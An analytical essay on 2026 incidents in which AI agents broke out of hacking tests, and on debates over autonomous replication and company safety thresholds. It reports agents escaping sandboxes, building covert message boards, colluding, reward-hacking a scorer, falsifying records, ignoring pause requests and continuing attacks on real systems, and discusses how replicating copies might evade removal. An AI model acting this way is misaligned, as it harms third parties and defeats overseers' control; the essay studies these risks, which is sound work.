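In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledges that no human directed the agents' actions. However, people had given the agents hacking exercises and reduced the usual safeguards for the test.

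OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. The agents hadn't multiplied by themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them discovered an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. These numbers are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records.

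A way of behaving spread among the agents. More than 50 were taking part within a few hours of the first message, which resembles instructions passing from agent to agent more than a worm spreading. One agent paused because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation cautions against reading too much into this, because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have brought together agents that were inclined to misbehave as well as persuading others to join them.

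The agents were looking for ways to cheat because many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. They rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Within about four hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They then concluded, from reading about the test, that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer. They spent days trying to fool the scorer, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so these efforts gained the agents nothing, even by their own standard.

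It did involve planning, though. A single agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Agents divided up the work, passed unfinished projects to one another, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR concludes that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. A time horizon wouldn't capture this, because it measures how one agent does on one task.

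Working together isn't always so productive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents with a shared forum were about as efficient as agents working separately when both searched the same code. The 45 agents with the forum found 266 security flaws in a set of programs, while the separate agents found 21, but the group used about four times as much computing, and roughly half of its finds were in code that the separate agents hadn't been told to search. The Hugging Face agents probably gained more from communicating because one agent's discovery could save hundreds of others from repeating it.

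The group was also badly run. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents did try to conceal things. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, all of them from small trials. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was the scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because a technique developed to fool a scorer could also fool a human investigator reading the same records.

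Neither kind of capability test would have predicted the attack very well. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had achieved only 15 per cent of the gain from a human technique in Epoch AI's research test, accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity. An unreleased model of comparable scale, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, accounted for almost all the rest. These shares depend on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. Still, OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the unreleased model had rewarded cheating, which became more common during the run.

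OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during exercises like these. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. The model's weights, and so its underlying ability, are the same in both settings, so measuring ability alone would not have revealed the difference.

The attack also shows that when people remove agents' means of communication without recognising it, the agents can rebuild it. Agents had left notes for one another as early as 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. In early July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the service the agents were using. This happened to erase the agents' messages, but the people in charge of the response hadn't realised that the agents were communicating. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's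 security monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its monitors of model reasoning weren't running on this test, but they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

Anderson notes that developers rarely test what groups of agents can do or tend to do. The exceptions he found in their published safety documents were some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition. Evaluators could test each agent in a group like this one separately, find nothing new, and still be surprised by what the group does.

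### Single agents that kept going

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in records its first search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

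Each run involved one instance of Claude working for between 10 and 34 hours, and it neither copied itself nor contacted other agents. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. People had told the models to attack, but only fictional targets.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise, and considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It later described Mythos 5 as reckless and the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the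 evidence left no doubt.

The later account is more convincing because it rests on experiments, while the first relied mainly on what the models had written about their own beliefs. The replays also undermined the most hopeful part of the July report, a sign that newer models might behave better. One unreleased model had stopped by itself when it realised its target was real, but when researchers reran the same situation, it usually continued the attack.

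These incidents also depended mostly on persistence. Mythos 5 overcame one obstacle after another for a single exercise, which takes some planning. It even used login details taken from one of a company's systems to get further into that company. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had aims beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

Mythos 5 made peace in 98 per cent of the runs in August, but in a simulation based on these incidents it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A model's propensity can evidently vary as much between settings as between models, so one reassuring result is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the next situation.

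Anderson describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer who maintains open-source software to accept malicious code. Instances of the model in separate test runs had coordinated with one another. Axios reports that Meta's models have also hacked real systems during testing.

### Attacks with people behind them

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November that AI-assisted attacks had become much more common since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). People launched these attacks, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising such attacks, but the NCSC attributes the trend to cheap AI models and widely available software that turns them into hacking agents.

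The agents made attacks faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses and gave the typical attacker no new abilities. An agent can try a hundred poorly protected companies overnight, most of which a human criminal would have been too bored to finish checking. None of this takes superior planning, and the agents did not use the elite exploits that made the worms of 2017 so damaging.

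The agents also did not have to copy themselves. People chose the targets and started as many agents as they could afford, much as OpenAI did for its test. If an attacker stops paying for computing, the agents stop. Once developers find the accounts, they can also cut off attackers who use resold access to closed models, but they cannot cut off those who run open-weight models.

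## Whether autonomous replication is a danger in itself or a yardstick for other dangers

An agent that could pay for its own computing would keep running after the person who started it had run out of money or lost interest. In the 2024 essay *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, and Épiphanie Gédéon argued that such agents would be a danger in their own right and that almost nobody was preparing for them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in the comments that people had mistaken a convenient test for a threat.

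### From a paying copy to a loss of control

Segerie argued that if renting a graphics processor costs $1 an hour, a copy of an AI that reliably earns more than that can pay for itself and save up for another copy. He expected the number of copies to grow exponentially and then level off, after which they would persist somewhat like an endemic virus.

He also thought that people could never remove the virus completely. Anyone could still download the original model, and a single copy lying dormant on a private computer could start the process again. Shutting down the internet would eventually starve cities, because deliveries depend on it.

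Natural selection would make replicating AI worse than a permanent nuisance. Copies that avoid deletion and gather resources leave more descendants, so the population would drift towards self-preservation and seeking power, and people would gradually lose control. Segerie put the probability of this at 60 per cent if AI systems could replicate and adapt fully, which includes hiding and resisting shutdown. He thought people might well stop early, clumsy versions, and he didn't expect the first capable ones to kill everyone. He guessed that the danger was between six months and five years away.

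*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) restates the case and argues that other dangerous capabilities make existing risks worse, while replication could put a system beyond human control altogether. It also assumes that an escaped system would keep improving while it hid, which Ngo doubted.

Ngo accepted that replication by a superintelligent system would be terrible. His objections concerned systems about as capable as people, or slightly more so, which would operate at the margins of society and constantly fight off attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to match the leading laboratories' pace of improvement with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would also have to fool the police.

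Meanwhile, companies would have deployed millions of other models, including on sensitive work such as building the next generation of AI. If some of those had harmful aims, they wouldn't need to steal computers or hide, because people would already have given them access. Ngo worried much more about this than about escaped copies.

### A test with a low bar

Ngo added that researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers but is easier to measure. He reported that Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that built the first ARA tests, regretted how much people had come to treat ARA as a threat model. The only evidence for this in the exchange is Ngo's account of their conversation.

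The early documents are more mixed than Ngo's summary suggests. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a 2023 post, proposed ARA as a tentative danger threshold. It reported that existing agents posed little risk because they failed so many simple tasks, and it sought to identify the point at which that reassurance would no longer hold. An early defence of the tests said that self-replication featured in some of the simplest stories of an AI takeover but was neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Researchers therefore chose ARA as a yardstick partly because it resembled a threat, which makes the later confusion easy to understand.

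One commenter defended autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a yardstick, arguing that a model's inability to do it mostly rules out direct danger from that model. If a model can do it, even a moderate ability to improve itself would make the situation look frightening. Ngo agreed with the first part but said it was true only because the bar was so low. He argued that most people could manage to buy computing power, whereas a plausible catastrophe would require expert or superhuman hacking. The commenter thought that ARA would take the skills of a decent software engineer, and Ngo conceded this without changing his conclusion.

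A replication test can help identify dangerous models even if it sets a low bar. Suppose a laboratory has 100 models, three of which could cause a catastrophe, and 30 pass the test, including all three dangerous ones. A model that fails is safe, while a model that passes has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 3 per cent before the test. If progress lets 90 of the 100 pass, that chance is only 3.3 per cent, and the test barely helps to identify the dangerous models. The steep rise in success rates since 2023 therefore supports Ngo's view of what a pass means, though it also makes Segerie's scenario more feasible.

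The weakest part of the defence is the example's assumption that every dangerous model can replicate. Another participant first claimed that an AI without the skill to avoid shutdown couldn't pose much of a threat. The commenter pointed out that it could still do serious harm with the access its developer had given it. The participant then narrowed the claim to rogue agents operating independently, which excludes an AI that acts as a trusted adviser and stays on its developer's servers.

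METR, which grew out of Christiano's organisation, agreed with parts of both positions. In November 2024 it published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considers AI agents that multiply without human control. According to Longterm Wiki, METR thought these agents might reach a scale equivalent to millions of people and found no decisive barrier to this. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* adds that METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of agents. Yet METR gave low priority to a threshold for replication itself, preferring to measure adaptation and general autonomy.

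### Whether a copy could earn its keep

Segerie's first premise has an economic problem. Companies will be running profitable agents under human supervision long before an agent can run a business alone. They will rent more computing and start more agents as long as this makes money. Competition will push down the price of AI services, push up the price of computing, or both, until little profit remains. A commenter on the 2024 essay argued that this would leave escaped copies without the margin they need to pay for their computing.

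The table shows the effect with invented figures. It assumes that a copy has to save $100 to set up another one.

| Situation | Earnings per hour | Computing cost per hour | Time to save $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few competitors | $1.50 | $1.00 | 8 days |
| Many competitors | $1.05 | $1.00 | 83 days |
| Companies with cheaper computing set the price | $0.70 | $1.00 | Never |
| The copy steals its computing | $0.70 | $0 | 6 days |

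The third row is realistic because large companies buy computing in bulk and already have customers. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post about agents that could spread by copying their text files, expects agents to be economically competitive because they can work for much less than a person. But an escaped agent would have to compete with other AI systems, which can work just as cheaply and don't have to hide. The post also reports that many experiments with self-funding agents have failed and some have succeeded, but that the successes are hard to separate from hype.

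Self-funding agents might earn more from crime than from lawful business. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* gives a probability of about 35 per cent that something like a flood of such agents will appear within a few years, some of them funded by scams and ransomware. One reader objected that criminal cartels and hostile intelligence services would dominate that market too, since they can run the same models at greater scale. Another replied that legitimate businesses would never use up the criminal opportunities. Both points seem right. Lawful competition doesn't make people harder to defraud, but a lone copy would have to find victims before better-funded criminals did, and each theft would give someone a reason to track the copy down.

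The last row of the table matters more. Guan and colleagues built a worm whose model could run on machines it had already captured, so its copies didn't have to earn money. This supports Segerie's conclusion but makes his first premise unnecessary, because the system steals computing power instead of buying it. It does have to find suitable machines, and their owners may want them back. Owners of expensive data-centre chips have good reason to notice unauthorised use, while the owner of a neglected office computer may not notice for months.

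The improvement in small open-weight models therefore supports Segerie's argument more than any other development since 2024. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card can run on hardware that nobody monitors closely. But the improvement still doesn't make it plausible that a copy could support itself through honest work, because every legitimate company can use the same models.

### Whether anyone could remove the last copy

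Segerie's second premise has held up well. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do after a catastrophically dangerous model leaked. If only a small group had the weights, the authorities might stop them from spreading, but it would be extremely hard to verify that no one had made another copy. A model that could replicate and adapt by itself could be even harder to shut down once released. The paper cites a RAND report that explores measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disrupt electronics on the ground, which suggests that few ordinary measures might work.

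Much simpler software has survived determined efforts to remove it. In 2021 police from eight countries seized servers and arrested people behind the malicious program Emotet. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that it was spreading again within a year. People brought Emotet back, so the case doesn't show that a program could recover by itself, but an AI system might be able to do some of what those people did.

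However, a population can be hard to eradicate without taking over. People have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, and none of the others has taken over the world. Copies could likewise survive for decades without growing in number if people removed them about as fast as new ones appeared. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought that roughly human-level agents would be hard to eliminate even with a concerted effort, as insurgent groups and hacker networks have been, but didn't claim that they could take even 5 per cent of the world's AI chips or that they should be the main worry. Ngo's argument requires only that people keep the copies marginal, which is much easier than deleting all of them.

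### Where the variation would come from

The claim that a surviving copy will seek power relies on an argument Hendrycks (2023) made about the AI industry as a whole in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He holds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. It may therefore make more money, which would lead other companies to copy it.

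Natural selection requires three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals have to differ, later generations have to resemble earlier ones, and some variants have to spread faster than others. Hendrycks also refers to the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. Let z be 1 for a copy with some trait and 0 for a copy without it, and let w be the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. If descendants inherit the trait exactly, the equation reduces to

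change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

where Cov(w, z), the covariance, measures how strongly having the trait goes with leaving more copies. Suppose that 10 per cent of copies are unusually good at avoiding deletion and leave three copies each, while the others leave 1.5. The covariance is 0.135 and the average w is 1.65, so the share with the trait rises by about 8 percentage points, to 18 per cent. After ten generations it is 99 per cent. But if all the copies are identical, the covariance is zero and nothing changes, however many generations pass.

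In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich ask where the mutations in AI evolution would come from and find no clear answer in Hendrycks's paper. Copying errors are an unlikely source because computers normally make identical copies. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate for complex cells of at most one per 10 billion letters of DNA in each generation. If two bits of a file count as one letter, errors at that rate would make about 11 changes in a model with 14 billion weights. Most would have no noticeable effect, and ordinary software would detect and correct them anyway.

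The text around the model is a better candidate. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents whose individual character fits in about 50 kilobytes of text files, which they can edit themselves. An agent that adds a line to its instructions creates a variant, and its copies inherit the change. In Anthropic's device study, agents did better at setting up new copies after reading notes left by earlier generations, so useful variation of this kind already exists in the laboratory. But notes cannot give a weak model abilities far beyond those in its weights.

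Agents could also take in software or whole models that others have made. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from unrelated bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out that evolving AI could also inherit acquired traits and improve its function by design. That would make change much faster than in biology but less like natural selection, because if an agent plans its own changes, the result depends on its goals as well as on which versions survive.

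### Who does the selecting

The companies that Hendrycks describes constantly release new models and adapt old ones, so there is plenty of variation, but it's unclear what selection would favour. Boudry and Friederich compare these systems to domestic animals, whose breeders decide which ones reproduce. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, and people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient. Other breeders have deliberately produced aggressive dogs, so Boudry and Friederich don't claim that a domesticated AI would be safe. They argue that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, and that competition by itself needn't produce selfishness.

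Hendrycks could answer that breeders don't see everything they select for. A company may choose the agent with the best sales figures without knowing that it misleads customers. An agent that already wanted to survive might also behave well only while people were choosing. Boudry and Friederich reply that this second possibility assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. They are right, but companies could still select for deception without knowing it. Models that learned to cheat on graded tasks are a small example of developers rewarding behaviour they didn't want.

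AI's growing role in building its successors shifts some of the breeding from people to models, which slightly supports Hendrycks's argument. Still, people decide which models to release and how many copies to run. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* calls today's AI evolution domesticated because humans set the benchmarks and control reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems competing and reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) likewise distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Escaped copies would be an ecosystem scenario, and the remaining dispute is about how close such scenarios are. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) argues that they are further off than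 *Evolvable AI* suggests. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat doesn't justify delaying cost-effective protection. This supports acting early but doesn't show that the danger is near. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for a repeatable way to measure whether an entire agent system, and not just its model, can evolve. Such a measure could help to settle the dispute.

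Boudry also treats computer viruses as a natural experiment. They have been spreading since the 1980s, now across billions of machines, and haven't taken over the internet. But *The Selfish Machine* itself lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they have no source of variation. People wrote the improvements, except in viruses designed to alter their own code. The history of viruses shows that defenders can live with self-copying software, but it hardly tests what would happen if that software could invent useful changes.

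Even with enough variation, selection might not favour power. Segerie mentions a simulation of evolution in which digital organisms learned to play dead to avoid elimination. Similarly, if defenders mostly catch the copies that steal money or seize many machines, the survivors may be quiet ones that use few resources. But seizing machines would let a copy reproduce faster, so selection could favour either kind, depending on how well people watch. Segerie's argument depends on more powerful copies being more likely to survive, and neither the simulation nor the experiments of 2026 show that they are.

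*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that training on long tasks might produce a drive to survive directly, without selection, because an agent with a long-term goal does better the longer it lasts and the more resources it controls. Boudry, writing in Quillette, considers this less certain than natural selection because it rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. If it is true, a model could have a drive to spread before it had ever been copied. It would also be a reason to worry about the models that companies train on long tasks and deploy themselves, which is closer to Ngo's concern.

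### Outside the laboratory and inside it

Ngo's claim that copies would have to keep pace with the leading laboratories looks weaker than it did in 2024. One commenter replied that copies with good hacking skills could steal the laboratories' progress. They may not need to steal it, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. An escaped agent could replace its model with a better one every few months without doing any research.

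However, it would be downloading what everyone else already had, including the people hunting for it. Defenders with access to the best closed models would stay ahead, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would make a four-month lead a bigger advantage. This supports Ngo's position, provided that defenders actually use those models. They would do little to protect a hospital that doesn't run them and hasn't updated its computers for years.

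Copies that tried to do their own research would be at an enormous disadvantage to the laboratories. Anthropic estimates that even 2 million cheap devices would match only about 40 data-centre chips, which casts doubt on one commenter's suggestion that skilled hackers might capture over 90 per cent of the internet and have more computing than the laboratories. If the pace of research depends equally on labour and computing, copies with 1 per cent as much of each as a laboratory would progress at 1 per cent of its speed.

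The balance could change if governments slowed the laboratories down. The commenter who defended the ARA yardstick worried that escaped systems would then catch up. Ngo answered that a world able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to throttle the copies. The commenter accepted that this would reduce the risk, but still guessed that powerful escaped systems could make a serious slowdown about 20 per cent less likely to work. Ngo's answer seems too optimistic, since officials know where to find a few large companies but not escaped copies. But a slowdown that also stopped the release of new open-weight models would cut off the copies' easiest source of improvement.

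Events inside laboratories mostly support Ngo. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents at leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or make one robust against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Those agents start with access to a company's best computers, so agents on stolen machines would probably find it even harder to keep a large operation going. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had OpenAI's computing power from the beginning.

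*Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* is about a danger close to the one Ngo ranked above replication, which is that systems well beyond current models but short of superintelligence might do catastrophic harm through sabotage. In the incidents of 2026, agents abused their access in pursuit of a test score. They didn't undermine an institution from within over months, so the incidents don't establish this danger either. Ngo was right about where agents would first get dangerous access, but his fear about what they would do with it is still as untested as Segerie's.

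Replication could also do great harm without leading to runaway influence. One participant in the 2024 discussion doubted that replication would cause a general loss of control unless robots were widespread, but thought it could be a cataclysm for the digital world, with banks failing and nearly every connected device under suspicion. Most of Ngo's objections don't apply to this danger, because a worm wouldn't have to make a profit, evolve or keep pace with any laboratory to disable hospitals and banks for a fortnight.

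## Which thresholds companies and governments attach to each

AI companies have had to take a position in this dispute because their safety policies must specify which abilities require stronger protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included replication in their first policies and later gave it less weight.

| Company | Replication in the first policy | Replication later |
|---|---|---|
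| Anthropic | Trigger for stronger safeguards (2023) | Checkpoint for further testing (2024), then no threshold (2026) |
| OpenAI | Part of a tracked category (2023) | Research category (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level (2024) | No separate level (2025) |

### Anthropic's move from copying to sabotage

In September 2023 Anthropic made ARA a trigger for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its package of stronger security and usage controls. In October 2024 it turned the trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but no safeguard would follow automatically. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic made the change because it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since decided that ARA, at the levels it first considered,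 didn't call for ASL-3.

Those levels were low by today's standards. Anthropic (2026) describes the autonomy benchmark in its first policy as tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so a checkpoint at the old level would probably flag every leading model and wouldn't help the company decide which one to worry about.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes. The changelog gives no separate reason. The current version, in force since July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily.

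Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closer than any other company policy to describing the trusted adviser in the opening scenario. It covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and what evidence people use to judge their safety. It might later apply in governments.

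Because the threshold depends on access as well as ability, the same model could be below it at a firm that uses it for proofreading and above it at a laboratory where it helps to train the next model. This fits the planning account, in which influence comes from what people hand over. It also makes the threshold harder to test, since no benchmark measures how much a company relies on its software. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

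### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked a category called model autonomy, which included replication. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category into three. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, so OpenAI tests for it whenever it deploys a model the framework covers, and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold. Replication and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, became research categories because OpenAI considered their threat models too immature. Research categories have no thresholds of their own, so replication no longer delays releases.

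A tracked category has to meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, and a threat model in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could cause it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Replication plausibly meets the last criterion, since nobody may be able to remove every copy. Severity is harder to establish, because OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya, at about $10 billion, falls far short of that. Halstead and Righetti's estimate of roughly $100 billion for a worst-case version would also fall short, unless hospital failures killed thousands.

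OpenAI also defines replication narrowly. To count, a system must survive, copy itself, acquire resources and do severe harm without using abilities from the tracked categories. An agent that hacks its way onto other people's machines uses a tracked ability, so it belongs under cybersecurity. The definition therefore covers only agents that rent their computers and pay for them with fraud or honest work. These agents are the least likely to last if competition drives down what a copy can earn. If OpenAI made replication a tracked category under this definition, the category would still exclude the kind of worm that Guan and colleagues built.

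Long-range autonomy is the nearest thing in OpenAI's framework to superior planning. If a model has this ability and reaches a High or Critical level in a tracked category, OpenAI proposes requiring a report on safeguards against the model itself. The only response listed for replication is to make replication a tracked category.

### Thresholds for deception and persuasion

OpenAI's first framework also tracked persuasion, with a Critical threshold for a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped the category because OpenAI judged that its risks didn't meet the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing. When thezvi asked OpenAI's o3 model, its answer also criticized the reasoning and recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a research category.

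The objection looks stronger now that AI has beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers. OpenAI's criteria suit harms that happen all at once, such as an attack on a power grid. An AI adviser that people trust a little more every month might never cause an event that anyone could count, even if it ended up making most of a company's decisions.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the research categories OpenAI announced in 2025 include whether a model can conceal its capabilities or evade safeguards. If OpenAI finds that a model underperforms on purpose in tests, it plans to find a way around this or assume the worst plausible score.

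The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. In February 2025 the company removed that level and added two for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model understands its situation well enough, and acts stealthily enough, to undermine human control. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The two companies had seen much the same evidence, so their different decisions on persuasion probably reflect how each defines serious harm.

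### What counts as a dramatic acceleration

Research is the only route to runaway influence for which all three companies have thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider this level reached if a research agent outperformed human scientists, or if new generations of models arrived in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches the lower High level, which requires tighter security, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

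Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects the rate of progress to double, so that two years' worth happens in one. In Anthropic's example, computing and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so their product grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year.

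The doubling must be relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed badly without AI. The company wants to catch the start of a runaway loop, which requires AI to do more than offset the growing difficulty of research.

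OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher than Anthropic's threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That rate would put a company roughly at Anthropic's threshold, but well below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level.

### Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026

In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July.

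Anthropic made the announcement in a document for investors, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain of this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

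There is a good argument for acting on a forecast, because benchmark scores describe research finished months ago, and Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier amendment that it failed to notice a past acceleration until after it happened. But outsiders haven't seen this forecast, so they can't check it. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR says redactions kept it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models.

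Development can continue after a model meets the threshold. Anthropic has promised to delay it only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The company plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. An outside reviewer must examine the full version of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. Anthropic also warns that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the safety assessments, so people should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

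*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Holding back releases would limit what customers can do with a new model, but it wouldn't in itself slow a research loop, which runs on models the company uses internally.

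### The European code and the Beijing statement

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats the two accounts more evenly than the companies do. Developers that sign it agree to assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. It lists both self-replication and long-horizon planning and strategising among the abilities that could contribute to such risks, but it sets no threshold for either. Each company defines its own risk tiers and decides which tier is unacceptable, so a developer that has dropped its replication threshold must still consider replication but doesn't have to restore the threshold.

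Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 that contains the strictest language on copying. Its first red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it combines copying and improvement much as von Neumann did. Further red lines cover systems that seek undue power and systems that mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines.

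The statement is not binding. Taken literally, it would also prohibit several models that anyone can already download, because they can copy themselves onto weakly protected machines. Its signatories set the threshold at having the ability at all, whereas the companies mostly base theirs on how much harm the ability could do.

### Whether other thresholds catch the same models

Companies downgraded replication as a risk while models were getting much better at it, and the steepest gains in the Palisade tests came after OpenAI had rewritten its framework. Defenders of the change can reply that the same models cross the thresholds for hacking and research before they would cross one for replication.

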